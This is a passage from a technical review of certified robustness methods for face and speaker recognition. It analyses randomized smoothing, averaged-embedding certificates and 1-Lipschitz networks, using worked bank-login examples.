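Pérez and colleagues tried five levels of equal noise (σ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and six of shaped noise (the values of s from 0.25 to 2.5 given earlier). Each certificate takes 10,100 passes through a matcher, so certifying 500 faces on three matchers at all eleven noise settings takes about 167 million passes. This amount of computation helps to explain why they certified so few faces. They also say they used StyleGAN instead of a newer diffusion model partly because it needs less computation.

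With equal noise, the average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace, 0.58 for the FaceNet model trained on CASIA-WebFace and 0.53 for the one trained on VGGFace2. With shaped noise, the average radius proxies were 0.56, 0.49 and 0.44.

Pérez and colleagues describe these results as the best certificates for each matcher across all noise levels, and call the graphs of certified accuracy "envelope curves". They may have chosen the best noise level separately for each face, or drawn one curve per noise level and kept the highest curve at each radius. The word "envelope" suggests the second method. Here is an invented example with three faces, where a radius of 0 means the smoothed model returned the wrong name.

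| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| σ = 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| Highest curve at each radius | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| Best noise level for each face | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

When a graph shows only the highest curve at each radius, each point on it is a valid result for one smoothed model with fixed noise. All three faces are certified to 0.3 at σ = 0.25, and one face is certified to 1.1 at σ = 0.75. But an operator has to choose one σ before anyone logs in, and no single model achieves both results, so the average of 0.63 does not describe any model the operator could run.

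Choosing the best noise level for each face causes more serious problems. An attack could then change which noise level is chosen, so the theorem would need a fix such as the memory described earlier. The chance of error also grows, from 0.1% for one certificate to as much as 0.5% for the best of five and 0.6% for the best of six. The researcher can ignore the wide noise's result for Ana because they know the name is wrong, but the bank doesn't know that. If the wide noise returned Ben with a radius of 0.9, a rule that keeps the result with the largest radius would identify Ana as Ben.

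Either method can produce a higher average than any single noise level does, so the published averages are best read as what the matchers might reach with a well-chosen σ for each purpose, not as the performance of a finished system.

### Where the region ends on a graph

Both graphs mark an identity-preserving region, but the text does not give the radius where it ends. That radius matters because the same number means different things for a ball and an ellipsoid. The table, computed from the five budgets, gives the largest copy of the region that fits inside a certificate for each of several possible radii.

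| Radius or proxy at the boundary | Ball | Ellipsoid shaped to the budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% of full size | 44% |
| 0.457 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 175% |
| 1 | 125% | 219% |

The boundary marking full coverage should be at 0.8 on the graph for equal noise and at 0.457 on the graph for shaped noise. Putting it at 0.457 on both would compare volumes and treat the balls as covering a region they do not cover. The attack graphs put the edge of the region at 1, so it would be easy to use 1 here by mistake, which would make shaped noise look much worse than it is.

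Anyone who repeats the experiment should also check that the program multiplies the covariance by s, not the noise widths. If it multiplied the widths by s but computed the proxy with √s, it would report twice the true reach at s = 0.25. The two versions agree at s = 1, so testing only that setting would not reveal the mistake.

### Does a small certificate show that a stronger attack would work?

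Pérez and colleagues found that certified accuracy within the region was "remarkably low". They argue that although the matchers had resisted many attacks, certification shows that stronger ones can fool them. They conclude that the matchers are extremely vulnerable to simple changes of appearance.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to a successful attack, so it can be small even when that distance is large. The argument treats the two as the same. As Eiras and colleagues write, the certified region depends on the base model, the input and the noise distribution, so a poor choice of noise can make the region small even when the model is sound. A large gallery can also make it small, because noise may spread the votes over so many lookalikes that the algorithm abstains.

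The argument also applies a result about the smoothed model to the base model. The two can differ greatly at s = 1, where only 3.7% of the noisy faces fall inside the region. The perfect matcher described earlier gets no certificate at this setting, although no attack inside the region can fool it.

A matcher can also be wrong about every face that matters and still get a certificate. Suppose it returns Ben for every face inside the region, including the original, and Ana for every face outside. Ana gets 96.3% of the votes, so r is about 1.79 and the certificate covers the whole region.

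Real matchers are unlikely to behave like either of these examples. But the examples show that we cannot infer the base model's weakness directly from the certificate, because at this noise level the certificate depends almost entirely on faces outside the region.

The PGD attacks are much better evidence. They show that the base models fail on 15% to 29% of the faces, minus any that no longer look like the same person after the changes. The claim that stronger attacks would do better is also true for ArcFace, which failed on more faces when the attack used twice as many steps and starting points. Judging by the attacks, Pérez and colleagues seem to be right about the base models. Whether "extremely vulnerable" is a fair description depends on how many of the altered faces a person would still recognize, which they did not test with a panel of viewers.

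Pérez and colleagues report attacks only on the original matchers, so their results don't show whether the smoothed models' certificates are small because the models are easy to fool or because the bound is crude. Testing this would require attacking the vote itself, which the same PGD procedure could do by averaging the gradient over many noisy faces at each step. If changes only slightly larger than the certified radius fooled a smoothed model, its certificates would be nearly as large as they could be. If the attack found no such changes anywhere in the region, the small certificates would probably reflect a crude bound.

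They add that weakness is to be expected, because ordinary training does not prepare a network for attacks. It does not prepare a network for the noise either, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The noise here produces altered faces instead of speckled ones, so the problem may be less severe, but a matcher trained on altered faces might get larger certificates. It would then be hard to say how much of the improvement came from resisting attacks and how much from voting more consistently on altered faces.

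### Is shaped noise worse?

The average fell for every matcher when Pérez and colleagues switched from equal to shaped noise, for example from 0.67 to 0.56 for ArcFace. This is correct as a comparison of volumes. To compare coverage, the table shows each average divided by the value at which that kind of certificate covers the whole identity-preserving region.

| Matcher | Average radius, equal noise | Divided by 0.8 | Average proxy, shaped noise | Divided by 0.457 |
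|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

With shaped noise, a certificate of average size covers the region for two of the matchers, but with equal noise it covers the region for none of them. The ranking of the two kinds of noise has reversed, although the certificates are the same.

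This reversal illustrates how much the measure matters and is not a new result about the matchers. An average does not give the share of faces covered. For ArcFace with equal noise, that share could be anywhere from zero to 84%, since a larger share with radii of at least 0.8 would push the average above 0.67. With shaped noise, the largest possible proxy at these settings is about 2.3, so an average of 0.56 means the share could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The two ranges overlap from 5% to 84%.

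Readers can settle the question from the graphs, where the share of faces covered is the height of the curve at 0.8 for equal noise and at 0.457 for shaped noise. With 500 faces, each share has a margin of error of up to about four percentage points. If the boundaries are in the right places, the remark that certified accuracy within the region was low suggests that neither share is high.

Pérez and colleagues say the proxies may be smaller because their choice of Σ was sub-optimal, and their attack results support this. They restricted FAB to one attribute at a time and recorded how many budgets it needed to fool each matcher. Multiplying those numbers by the budgets gives the distance in the generator's units.

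| Attribute | Budget | ArcFace | FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | FaceNet, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Age | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Smile | 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

To get a large volume, the noise should be wide in the directions where the matcher's decision is stable. For the two FaceNet models, the distances are similar for every attribute except pose, so equal noise suits them fairly well. For ArcFace, gender has the largest distance, but shaped noise gives gender the narrowest width because its budget is the smallest. The budgets reflect how much a face can change and still be recognizable to a human viewer, which may differ from what the matcher tolerates. The distances are only a rough guide, because the attack used to find them often overshoots and Pérez and colleagues consider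 the gender results unreliable at such large changes.

The range of noise levels may have contributed as well. The geometric mean of the five widths determines how much volume a given vote certifies, and it ran from 0.1 to 1 for equal noise but only from 0.23 to 0.72 for shaped noise. Because Pérez and colleagues kept the best result over all levels, the wider range could help equal noise but not hurt it. For example, the narrowest equal noise might have certified a small radius for a difficult face that the matcher failed to recognize at every level of shaped noise.

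However, a Σ that is better for volume could be worse for coverage. A vote that gives r = 1.6 covers the region only if each noise width is at least its budget divided by 1.6. Shaped noise meets all five minimums exactly. Equal noise has to use the minimum for smile, σ = 0.5, on every attribute. That is 1.6 times the minimum for pose, age and eyeglasses, and four times the minimum for gender. About 69% of the noisy faces then exceed the gender budget, and only about 2.3% fall inside the region. Shaped noise at s = 0.5 can cover the region with a slightly weaker vote, 92.1% instead of 94.5%, and leaves 15% of the noisy faces inside. For an operator who wants to cover this region, shaped noise is the more promising choice, regardless of which kind produces the larger average.

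No one seems to have published an independent replication of the face experiment, or repeated it with noise-trained matchers or a different Σ. A later paper, Paik et al.'s *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, uses a method without noise. Its networks are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the output never moves further than the input does, and it derives how large a change the guarantee covers for a given pair of face images. Here too, the size of the certificates depended heavily on training. The certified changes were very small when Paik et al. applied a training method to typical face recognition systems, and much larger when they used an alternative training method.

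## From a fixed list of identities to a similarity threshold

Pérez and colleagues certified that their smoothed matcher keeps returning the same enrolled person as the face changes. Ana's bank instead compares one score with a threshold, so a valid certificate that the matcher keeps returning Ana's name does not determine whether she can log in.

### A certified name and a failed login

Suppose that under noise, Ana's probe scores about 0.30 against her own template and about 0.10 against everyone else's. In a closed search, her template is the best match for 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies, which at σ = 0.5 gives a certified radius of 1.1. But if the bank's threshold is 0.50, almost every noisy copy fails the login. The certificate depends on which template scores highest, not on how high it scores, so lowering every score by the same amount would not change it.

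A stranger's photograph can also get a large radius in a closed search, if the search returns Ben for nearly every noisy copy.

### Enrolling one more customer

The name certificate also holds only for the gallery used to compute it. Suppose Ana's sister Dana opens an account and is added to the gallery, and 1,200 of the 9,900 noisy copies that used to match Ana now match Dana. Ana keeps 8,700 votes, and her radius falls from 1.1 to 0.54. A change of length 0.8 could not alter the answer before Dana was added, but now it may, even though Ana's photograph and the network are the same.

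Deleting a customer can change the result for those who remain. Suppose Ana has 40% of the votes, Ben 35% and Chloe 25%. If Ben closes his account and all his votes go to Chloe, Chloe wins. Ana cannot lose this way if she has more than half of the votes. A certificate from Cohen and colleagues' algorithm guarantees her that majority throughout the ball, so it still holds if any other customer is deleted, whereas a certificate computed from both pA and pB may not.

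After an enrolment, the bank can recertify a probe without running the network again if it has kept the probe's 10,000 noisy embeddings, which take up about 20 megabytes. It compares them with the new template and computes a new bound on pA, which is valid as long as nobody chose the template with knowledge of the stored noise. The failure probability α then applies to each gallery separately, so the chance that at least one of many certificates is wrong grows with the number of enrolments.

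### Voting on acceptance

For verification, the bank can smooth the login decision. The base model f now returns "accept" if the cosine similarity between the probe's embedding and Ana's template is at least T, and "reject" otherwise. The smoothed model g returns whichever answer is more common over the noisy copies. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base model with a fixed list of answers, and this one has two.

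If a share p of the noisy copies pass, g's decision stays the same for every change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) when it accepts, or σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) when it rejects.

The two results protect against different attacks, evasion and impersonation. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies of Ana's photograph pass at σ = 0.5, no change shorter than 1.1 can make the vote reject her. If Ben claims to be Ana and all 10,000 noisy copies of his photograph fail at the same σ, no change to his photograph shorter than 1.6 can make the vote accept it.

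Enrolling other customers, such as Dana, does not change either certificate, because the bank compares the probe only with Ana's template.

A watchlist can use the same idea by holding a separate vote for each template and returning everyone the probe matches. Each new enrolment adds one vote and leaves the earlier certificates intact. To certify that a stranger matches nobody, the operator needs a certified rejection against every template. The overall radius is the smallest of the individual radii, and the overall failure probability is at most the sum of the individual ones. With 1,000 templates and α at one in a million for each, that sum is one in a thousand. All the votes can share the same noisy embeddings, so the network still runs only 10,000 times.

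### A new threshold and new error rates

The vote accepts Ana when at least half of the noisy copies of her photograph score T or more, or equivalently, when their median score is at least T. That median can be well below the clean photograph's score. If the clean photograph scores 0.62 and the median noisy copy scores 0.48, then at T = 0.50 the base model accepts her but the vote rejects her.

The bank could lower T, but it would first have to check how noise affects impostors' scores. A network that wasn't trained on noisy faces might give them all similar embeddings, which would raise impostors' scores while lowering those of genuine users. The vendor's published false match rate therefore does not apply to the smoothed matcher, and the bank has to measure both error rates again using the vote.

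Results from voice recognition give an idea of how much smoothing can reduce accuracy. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024) compared two networks with smoothed versions that average embeddings over noisy recordings. With smoothing, the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common) rose from 0.34% to 0.89% for one network and from 1.17% to 1.40% for the other. The increase was larger for the more accurate network, whose error rate grew by a factor of 2.6.

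The bank can also require a share q of the noisy copies to pass instead of one half. The radius for acceptance is then σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), and the radius for rejection is σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)). The table gives the radii when 99% of Ana's noisy copies pass and 2% of Ben's do, ignoring sampling error.

| Share that must pass | Radius for accepting Ana | Radius for rejecting Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.33σ | 2.05σ |
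| 90% | 1.04σ | 3.34σ |

The two radii add up to 4.38σ in both rows. Raising q therefore reduces protection against lockouts and increases protection against break-ins by the same amount, which many banks would consider a good trade.

The votes also give a guarantee about the score. If at least 69% of the noisy copies pass a threshold, at least half will still pass after a change of length 0.5σ, because Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69. This is true for every threshold, so the median noisy score after the change is at least the score that 69% of the noisy copies reach now. If Ana's noisy scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.05, that score is 0.625.

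### Averaging embeddings instead of decisions

A vote requires a template. Several groups have instead tried to certify the embedding, so that one guarantee about Ana's photograph could apply to any template and threshold.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) replaces the embedding f(x), a vector of length one, with g(x), the average embedding of noisy copies of x. The paper is about few-shot learning, where a network has to recognize new categories from a handful of examples. The network compares an image's embedding with a prototype of each category, just as a face matcher compares a probe with templates.

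They proved that the averaged embedding moves slowly:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ √(2/π) · ‖δ‖₂/σ ≈ 0.80 ‖δ‖₂/σ.

The 0.80 comes from multiplying 0.40 by 2. Shifting a Gaussian by a small distance ε moves about 0.40ε/σ of its probability. At worst, each piece that moves replaces one embedding with its opposite, a distance of 2 away, so the average embedding moves by at most about 0.80ε/σ. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels or the number of dimensions in the embedding.

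A function whose output moves at most L times as far as its input is called L-Lipschitz. If the averaged embedding lies a distance γ from the boundary where another template becomes the nearest, then no change shorter than γ/L ≈ 1.25σγ can alter the nearest template. For templates of length one,

γ = (similarity to Ana − similarity to Ben) / (distance between their templates),

where "similarity" is the average over the noisy copies.

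In an invented example, noisy copies of Ana's image have a mean similarity of 0.65 with her own template and 0.20 with Ben's, and the two templates have a cosine similarity of 0.10. The templates are √(2 − 0.2) ≈ 1.34 apart, so γ = 0.45/1.34 ≈ 0.34, and the certified radius is 0.42σ.

Two details in the published theorem need correcting before a bank could use it. The printed formula for γ divides by the squared distance between the templates, but the proof shows it should divide by the distance itself. For Ana and Ben, the misprint only makes the radius too small. But if two customers look alike and their templates are 0.8 apart, the printed γ is 25% too large, and the certified radius may be too large as well.

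The theorem's other problem is that it uses only the two nearest templates. Suppose the averaged embedding has a similarity of 0.60 with Ana, 0.40 with Dana and 0.35 with Ben, and Ana's template is 0.8 from Dana's and 1.3 from Ben's. Dana is the runner-up, and the boundary with her is 0.20/0.8 = 0.25 away, but the boundary with Ben is only 0.25/1.3 ≈ 0.19 away. A movement of 0.2 towards Ben would therefore change the answer, even though the certificate computed from Dana would still cover it. Computing γ for every other template and keeping the smallest fixes this.

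Estimating γ is tricky because the squared distance from a sample average to a template includes the scatter of the sample, which makes it too large on average. Pautov and colleagues avoid this by drawing two independent batches and multiplying the two differences from the template. They draw noisy copies until the confidence intervals for the nearest templates no longer overlap, up to 500,000 copies. In their main experiments, they ran the algorithm on 500 images from each of three collections, including photographs of birds, and it abstained on 1.2% to 3.8% of them. On the bird photographs, a run with a small network took 0.04 seconds for 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds for 100,000.

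### The same idea for voices

Korzh and colleagues improved the bound by looking only at the direction that matters. The step from Ben's template to Ana's defines a direction, and each noisy embedding has a component along it between −1 and 1. Rescaling this component to run from 0 to 1 gives a number that behaves like a vote, and the half-space argument then applies to its average. The resulting radius is

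R = σΦ⁻¹(½ + γ/2).

The new formula never gives a radius smaller than 1.25σγ. In the example it gives 0.43σ instead of 0.42σ. If γ were 0.8, it would give 1.28σ instead of 1.00σ, so it helps most when the embedding is already far from the boundary. Korzh and colleagues call the improvement in their experiments marginal. They quote the older method with the squared distance, so if their code also used that version, part of the improvement for speakers with very different voices comes from the misprint. Their theorem also relies on the two nearest templates and needs the same correction.

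The experiments used 1,118 enrolled speakers, with five recordings per template and three-second test recordings. Computing a certificate with up to 100,000 noisy copies took about 30 seconds for one network and 120 for the other. Certified accuracy fell as more speakers enrolled, which one would expect from the nearest-template rule.

At the default noise level of σ = 0.01, the certified radii on the graphs are only a few thousandths. A three-second recording has 48,000 values, so a change of length 0.004 spread evenly alters each value by about 0.00002. If the values run from −1 to 1, this is less than one step of the 16-bit scale on which computers usually store sound. Actual attacks needed far larger changes to succeed, although Korzh and colleagues point out that stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

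The total failure probability is also much higher than α. The algorithm needs a correct confidence interval for each of the 1,118 speakers and for the final bound, and each interval may fail with probability α. Korzh and colleagues give the total as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1) for K speakers, which comes to 67% at their default α = 0.001. The intervals are conservative, so the true rate of wrong certificates is probably much lower, but the formal guarantee is weak. Reducing α enough to bring the total down to 0.1% would fix this, and it only roughly doubles the number of copies needed for the same precision.

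Korzh and colleagues' formula cannot certify verification because it requires two templates. They conclude that their method cannot certify verification either, but the argument behind the formula also works with a single template. The next comparison uses that single-template version.

They also found that plain smoothing over a fixed list of speakers gives larger radii than their own method. They prefer averaged embeddings because a system trained to compare voices may not produce probabilities for a fixed list of speakers. But a matcher can always turn its similarities into a vote, so this advantage of averaged embeddings is smaller than it seems.

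### The centre of half the embeddings

An average is sensitive to outliers. If the face detector fails on a tenth of the noisy copies and the network embeds a patch of wallpaper instead, those embeddings pull the average away from the embeddings of Ana's face. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead uses the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. This method works for any output with a suitable measure of distance, including images and sets.

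For a given attack size ε, their guarantee limits how far the output can move. Let R be large enough that a ball of radius R around the original centre still contains more than half of the outputs after any change to the input of size up to ε. The smallest ball containing at least half of the altered input's outputs must share a point with this ball, since the first contains more than half of the same outputs. The smallest ball's radius is at most R, because the first ball also contains at least half of the outputs. The two centres are therefore at most 2R apart.

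To find R, the algorithm measures how far the noisy outputs lie from the centre. The half-space argument again gives the fraction that must be inside the ball before the attack for more than half to be inside after it. At ε = 0.5σ, with the safety margin that Kumar and Goldstein use, that fraction is about 74%. Finding the exact centre can be very slow, so they use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit from 2R to 3R.

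That factor of three seriously weakens the guarantee for a face matcher. Suppose 74% of Ana's noisy embeddings lie within 0.45 of the centre, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.90. The exact method would guarantee a cosine of about 0.60 between the centres before and after the attack. The practical method allows a movement of 1.35, which guarantees a cosine of only 0.09. Measuring cosine distance directly does not help, because it satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two, which makes the resulting guarantee slightly weaker.

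The method also takes a lot of computation, with 10,000 copies to find the centre and normally a million to certify it. Kumar and Goldstein report one to three minutes per input, at a total failure probability of 1%.

Centre smoothing seems better suited to face detection, the step before the embedding. Kumar and Goldstein certified the box that a standard detector draws around a face, using 5,000 noisy copies to find the centre and 10,000 for the certificate. For changes of length up to 0.5, with σ at half that length, the typical guarantee was that the new box overlaps the old one by at least 80%. This addresses a weakness, because a commercial detector often lost faces under light noise. It does not certify the match, though, because a slightly different crop can produce a different embedding. A vote on whether to accept the match covers both steps if the detector is run on every noisy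 copy.

### A bound on the cosine

A matcher works with cosines, and Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, state their guarantee in those terms. They measure how well the noisy embeddings agree with the clean one:

Ŝ = ½ (1 + the average cosine between f(x + noise) and f(x)).

Ŝ is 1 if noise never moves the embedding and 0.5 if the noisy embeddings are on average at right angles to the clean one. For every change up to ε, the averaged embedding g of the altered image then satisfies

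cos(g(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is larger than ε/σ. The proof rescales each cosine to a number between 0 and 1 and applies the half-space argument to the average. The embedding on the left is smoothed and the one on the right is not, so the bound covers the effect of the noise as well as that of the attack.

Suppose ε = 0.5σ and Ŝ = 0.95, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645, the bound is 2Φ(1.145) − 1 ≈ 0.75. The smoothed embedding therefore keeps a cosine of at least about 0.75 with Ana's clean embedding, whatever change of size up to ε an attacker makes.

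The bank, however, compares Ana's probe with her template, not with the clean probe. Suppose her clean probe has a cosine of 0.70 with the template, an angle of 45.6°. The attacked embedding may be up to 41.6° from the clean one. In the worst case it has moved directly away from the template, so the angles add up to 87.2°, and the guaranteed cosine with the template is only 0.05. Xia and colleagues give the general formula for this step. A guaranteed cosine of 0.05 is below any sensible threshold, so it doesn't assure the bank that the attacked probe would still match.

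### Measure the score that the matcher uses

Applying the same bound directly to the similarity with Ana's template is much better. Suppose her noisy copies have a mean similarity of 0.65 with the template. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is 0.825, and Φ⁻¹(0.825) ≈ 0.935. After a change of 0.5σ, the mean similarity is at least 2Φ(0.435) − 1 ≈ 0.34.

The direct bound improves on the angle calculation because it uses the measured effect of the noise and assumes the worst only about the attack, whereas the angle calculation assumes the worst about both. With no attack (ε = 0), the embedding bound gives a cosine of 0.90 with the clean probe, and adding the angles guarantees a similarity of only 0.32 with the template, although the bank measured a mean of 0.65. The noise moved Ana's embeddings by about 26° on average, but mostly in directions that hardly affect the similarity with her template.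 The angle calculation treats all of this movement as being away from the template.

The same problem affects searches. Xia and colleagues certify the top match by computing how far the embedding can turn before another candidate overtakes it. Unlike the two earlier methods, theirs correctly checks every competitor. If Ana's clean probe has a cosine of 0.70 with her template and 0.20 with Ben's, and the templates have a cosine of 0.10 with each other, the embedding must keep a cosine of about 0.93 with its clean version for Ana to stay the top match. An Ŝ of 0.95 guarantees a cosine of only 0.90 even without an attack, so the method gives no certificate. The method of Korzh and colleagues gave 0.43σ in nearly the same situation, because it measures the noisy similarities with both templates.

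Even the direct bound uses very little information. A mean similarity of 0.65 could come from noisy copies that all score close to 0.65, or from 82.5% that score 1 and 17.5% that score −1. The bound has to allow for the second case, in which an attacker can lower the mean quickly by making copies that score −1 more common. A vote counts how many copies fall below the threshold, so it distinguishes the two cases.

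The table compares the guarantees after a change of 0.5σ, ignoring sampling error and assuming Ana's noisy scores have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| What the matcher certifies | What it measures | Guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the clean probe, then adds angles | Mean cosine 0.90 with the clean probe | 0.05 |
| Mean noisy score against the template | Mean 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Median noisy score against the template | The whole spread of scores | 0.625 |

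At a threshold of 0.50, the mean score certifies Ana's acceptance only up to a radius of 0.26σ. A vote over the same noisy embeddings, with 10,000 copies, certifies it up to about 2.7σ, ten times as far.

The mean also works poorly for certifying both acceptance and rejection with one threshold. If Ben's noisy copies have a mean similarity of 0.10 with Ana's template, a change of 0.5σ could raise it to 0.47. The bank would need a threshold of at most 0.34 to certify Ana's acceptance and one above 0.47 to certify Ben's rejection. A single threshold can do both only for changes up to 0.40σ.

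The second half of that calculation applies only to the unscaled mean embedding. This mean has length less than one, and scaling it back to length one raises every positive similarity. That can only help Ana, but it can raise Ben's similarity above the proved limit. To certify rejections, the matcher has to compare the threshold with similarities computed from the unscaled mean.

### What Feature-Space Smoothing achieved

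Xia and colleagues tested their method on general image encoders, including CLIP, which embeds pictures and captions in the same space. Unmodified encoders did badly. At σ = 0.5, the average radius within which CLIP kept a cosine of at least 0.5 with its clean embedding was 0.10. Adding a denoiser before the encoder and a small correcting network after it, without retraining the encoder, raised the average to 0.46. The same additions could probably improve a face matcher, though, as noted earlier, the denoiser might restore the wrong person's features.

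For classification, the method did about as well as plain smoothing. With the SigLIP 2 encoder, it certified 81.3% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 80.9% for plain smoothing with the same additions. Both figures cover only 50 ImageNet categories, so they are not comparable with results for all 1,000.

It did much worse at finding the right caption for a photograph among thousands. At σ = 0.125, SigLIP 2 was correct for 65.4% of photographs after smoothing, but the certified share was 32.4% at a radius of 0.125 and 4.8% at 0.375. Xia and colleagues explain that many captions are similar, so the margin between the right one and the next closest is small. A large gallery of faces has the same problem, so these results are a better guide to face search than those for 50 well-separated categories.

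Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies. Xia and colleagues apparently put the sample estimate of Ŝ into the formula, although they used a lower confidence bound for plain smoothing. With a standard bound at α = 0.001, an estimate of 0.95 would become 0.93, and the guaranteed cosine in the example would drop from 0.75 to 0.68. Without this modest correction, the result is not a certificate with a known failure probability.

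The bound seems far from the true limit. A strong attack on CLIP with the added networks failed to push the cosine below 0.5 on any image with perturbations of length 1, and failed on 58% of images at length 4. Xia and colleagues also tested systems that answer questions about pictures. Averaging eight noisy copies of each picture made attacks much less successful and added about 0.36 seconds per picture, but eight copies are far too few for a certificate.

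### A network that cannot move far

All these methods add noise to make a network's output change slowly. Paik et al. instead use 1-Lipschitz networks and show that this property is enough to certify verification. They argue that most work on certificates concerns classifiers with a fixed list of answers, whereas a face recognition system has to handle people it has never seen.

The geometry behind a limit for one pair of face images is simple. Before the matcher scales it to length one, the network's output for Ana's probe has some length m, which researchers call the feature norm. A change of length ε moves the output by at most ε, and this can turn it by at most the angle whose sine is ε/m. If the probe is at an angle θ to the template and the threshold corresponds to an angle θ_T, the matcher keeps accepting Ana for every change shorter than

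R = m · sin(θ_T − θ).

With a cosine of 0.70 and a threshold of 0.50, the angles are 45.6° and 60°, so R ≈ 0.25m. For an impostor whose angle exceeds the threshold angle by less than 90°, the two angles are swapped in the formula.

The radius is proportional to m, but the cosine does not depend on m, which may explain why Paik et al. obtained very small limits when they trained a typical face recognition system. The usual training methods scale every embedding to length one before computing the error, so the error is the same whether m is 0.01 or 10. Training therefore does not reward longer outputs, and a 1-Lipschitz network can separate people by angle more easily when its outputs are short. Paik et al. tested their alternative training method in what they call a proof-of-concept implementation.

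The value of m is limited because two outputs cannot be further apart than the photographs that produced them. Two aligned crops that differ by 0.2 in every colour value are about 39 apart. If the network maps them to perpendicular features of equal norm, that norm is at most 39/√2 ≈ 27. A certified radius of several units is still possible at the example's angles, if training can find such a network.

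The same formula applies to the averaged embedding of Pautov and colleagues, which becomes 1-Lipschitz when multiplied by 1.25σ. Its feature norm is then at most 1.25σ, or 0.63 at σ = 0.5. A deterministic network with equally good angles would get a larger radius once its feature norm exceeded 0.63. To match the vote's radius of 2.7σ, or 1.35, it would need a norm of about 5.4.

The deterministic method needs only one pass through the network, and the bank can use the stored output to recompute R for a new threshold or template. The table compares the running time of this method with that of certifying embeddings with noise. The times come from different networks and graphics processors, so the comparison is only rough.

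| Method | What the certificate limits | Noisy copies | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pautov and colleagues | Change of nearest template | 1,000 to 500,000 | 0.04 s for 1,000, 4.7 s for 100,000 |
| Korzh and colleagues | Change of nearest speaker | Up to 100,000 | 30 or 120 s |
| Kumar and Goldstein | Distance the output moves | Usually 1,010,000 | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Xia and colleagues | Cosine with the clean embedding | 10,000 | Not given for certificates |
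| Paik et al. | Change of decision for one pair | None | One network pass |

Deterministic certification usually reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the best deterministic networks certified far fewer images than smoothing with a large denoiser, and a 1-Lipschitz face matcher may likewise separate people less well than a smoothed one. To test this, a tester could set both matchers to the same false match rate on unaltered photographs. The tester could then compare, at the same pixel radius, the share of genuine pairs that each certifies as accepted and the share of impostor pairs that each certifies as rejected.

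## What the guarantee leaves out

Pérez and colleagues generated every face in their experiment, so they knew each latent code exactly, but Ana's bank has only a photograph. To give her an attribute certificate, the bank would have to find a latent code from which the generator reproduces her face. It would also have to assume that changing five numbers can represent everything she or an attacker might do to her appearance.

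### From a photograph to a latent code

Researchers call the search for a photograph's code "inversion" and usually leave it to an encoder, a network trained to run the generator backwards. The redrawn face is only a copy, and *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (2024) describes a trade-off between how faithful the copy is and how easy it is to edit. A single list of 512 numbers, which Pérez and colleagues used, is easy to edit but can reproduce only a limited range of photographs faithfully. Giving each layer of the generator its own list produces a closer copy but makes editing harder. The e4e encoder, which *NAMESAKES* (2026) uses to blend faces, returns 18 lists of 512 numbers. The theorem would still apply to this larger code, but someone would have to check again that the pose direction turns the head and that the budgets preserve identity.

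The theorem does not account for the identity a face can lose in inversion. A related task, rebuilding a face from its embedding, gives a rough idea of the size of this loss. *LBFTI* (2026) reports that ArcFace accepted 95% of its rebuilt faces at a false match rate of 0.1% on LFW, a standard set of celebrity photographs. It puts this about 30% above earlier methods. With copies of that quality, a bank would turn away about one genuine customer in twenty before adding any noise. Inversion could lose less identity, because a photograph contains more information than an embedding, but it could also lose more, because e4e has to produce codes that are easy to edit as well as faces that look right.

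Suppose Ana turns her head and takes a second photograph. Even with a perfect copy, the certificate covers the new code only if it differs from the first by an exact combination of the five attribute directions. But the light and her hair will have changed slightly too, which moves the code in other directions. If the difference were random, only about a tenth of its length (√(5/512) ≈ 0.10) would lie along the five attribute directions. A head turn is not random, but if any part of the difference lies outside those directions, the certificate does not cover the new code. The bank could add noise to all 512 numbers instead, but noise of the same width would then be about ten times as long and would alter everything about the face, so the vote would probably be much weaker.

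A certificate for all 512 numbers would still not cover attacks on the encoder, because a tiny change to the photograph might move the code a long way. If the code moves at most L times as far as the photograph, a radius of ρ for the code gives a radius of ρ/L for the photograph. Researchers usually bound L by multiplying the bounds for each layer. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) puts this product at 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰ for commonly smoothed deep networks, which makes the radius for the photograph practically zero.

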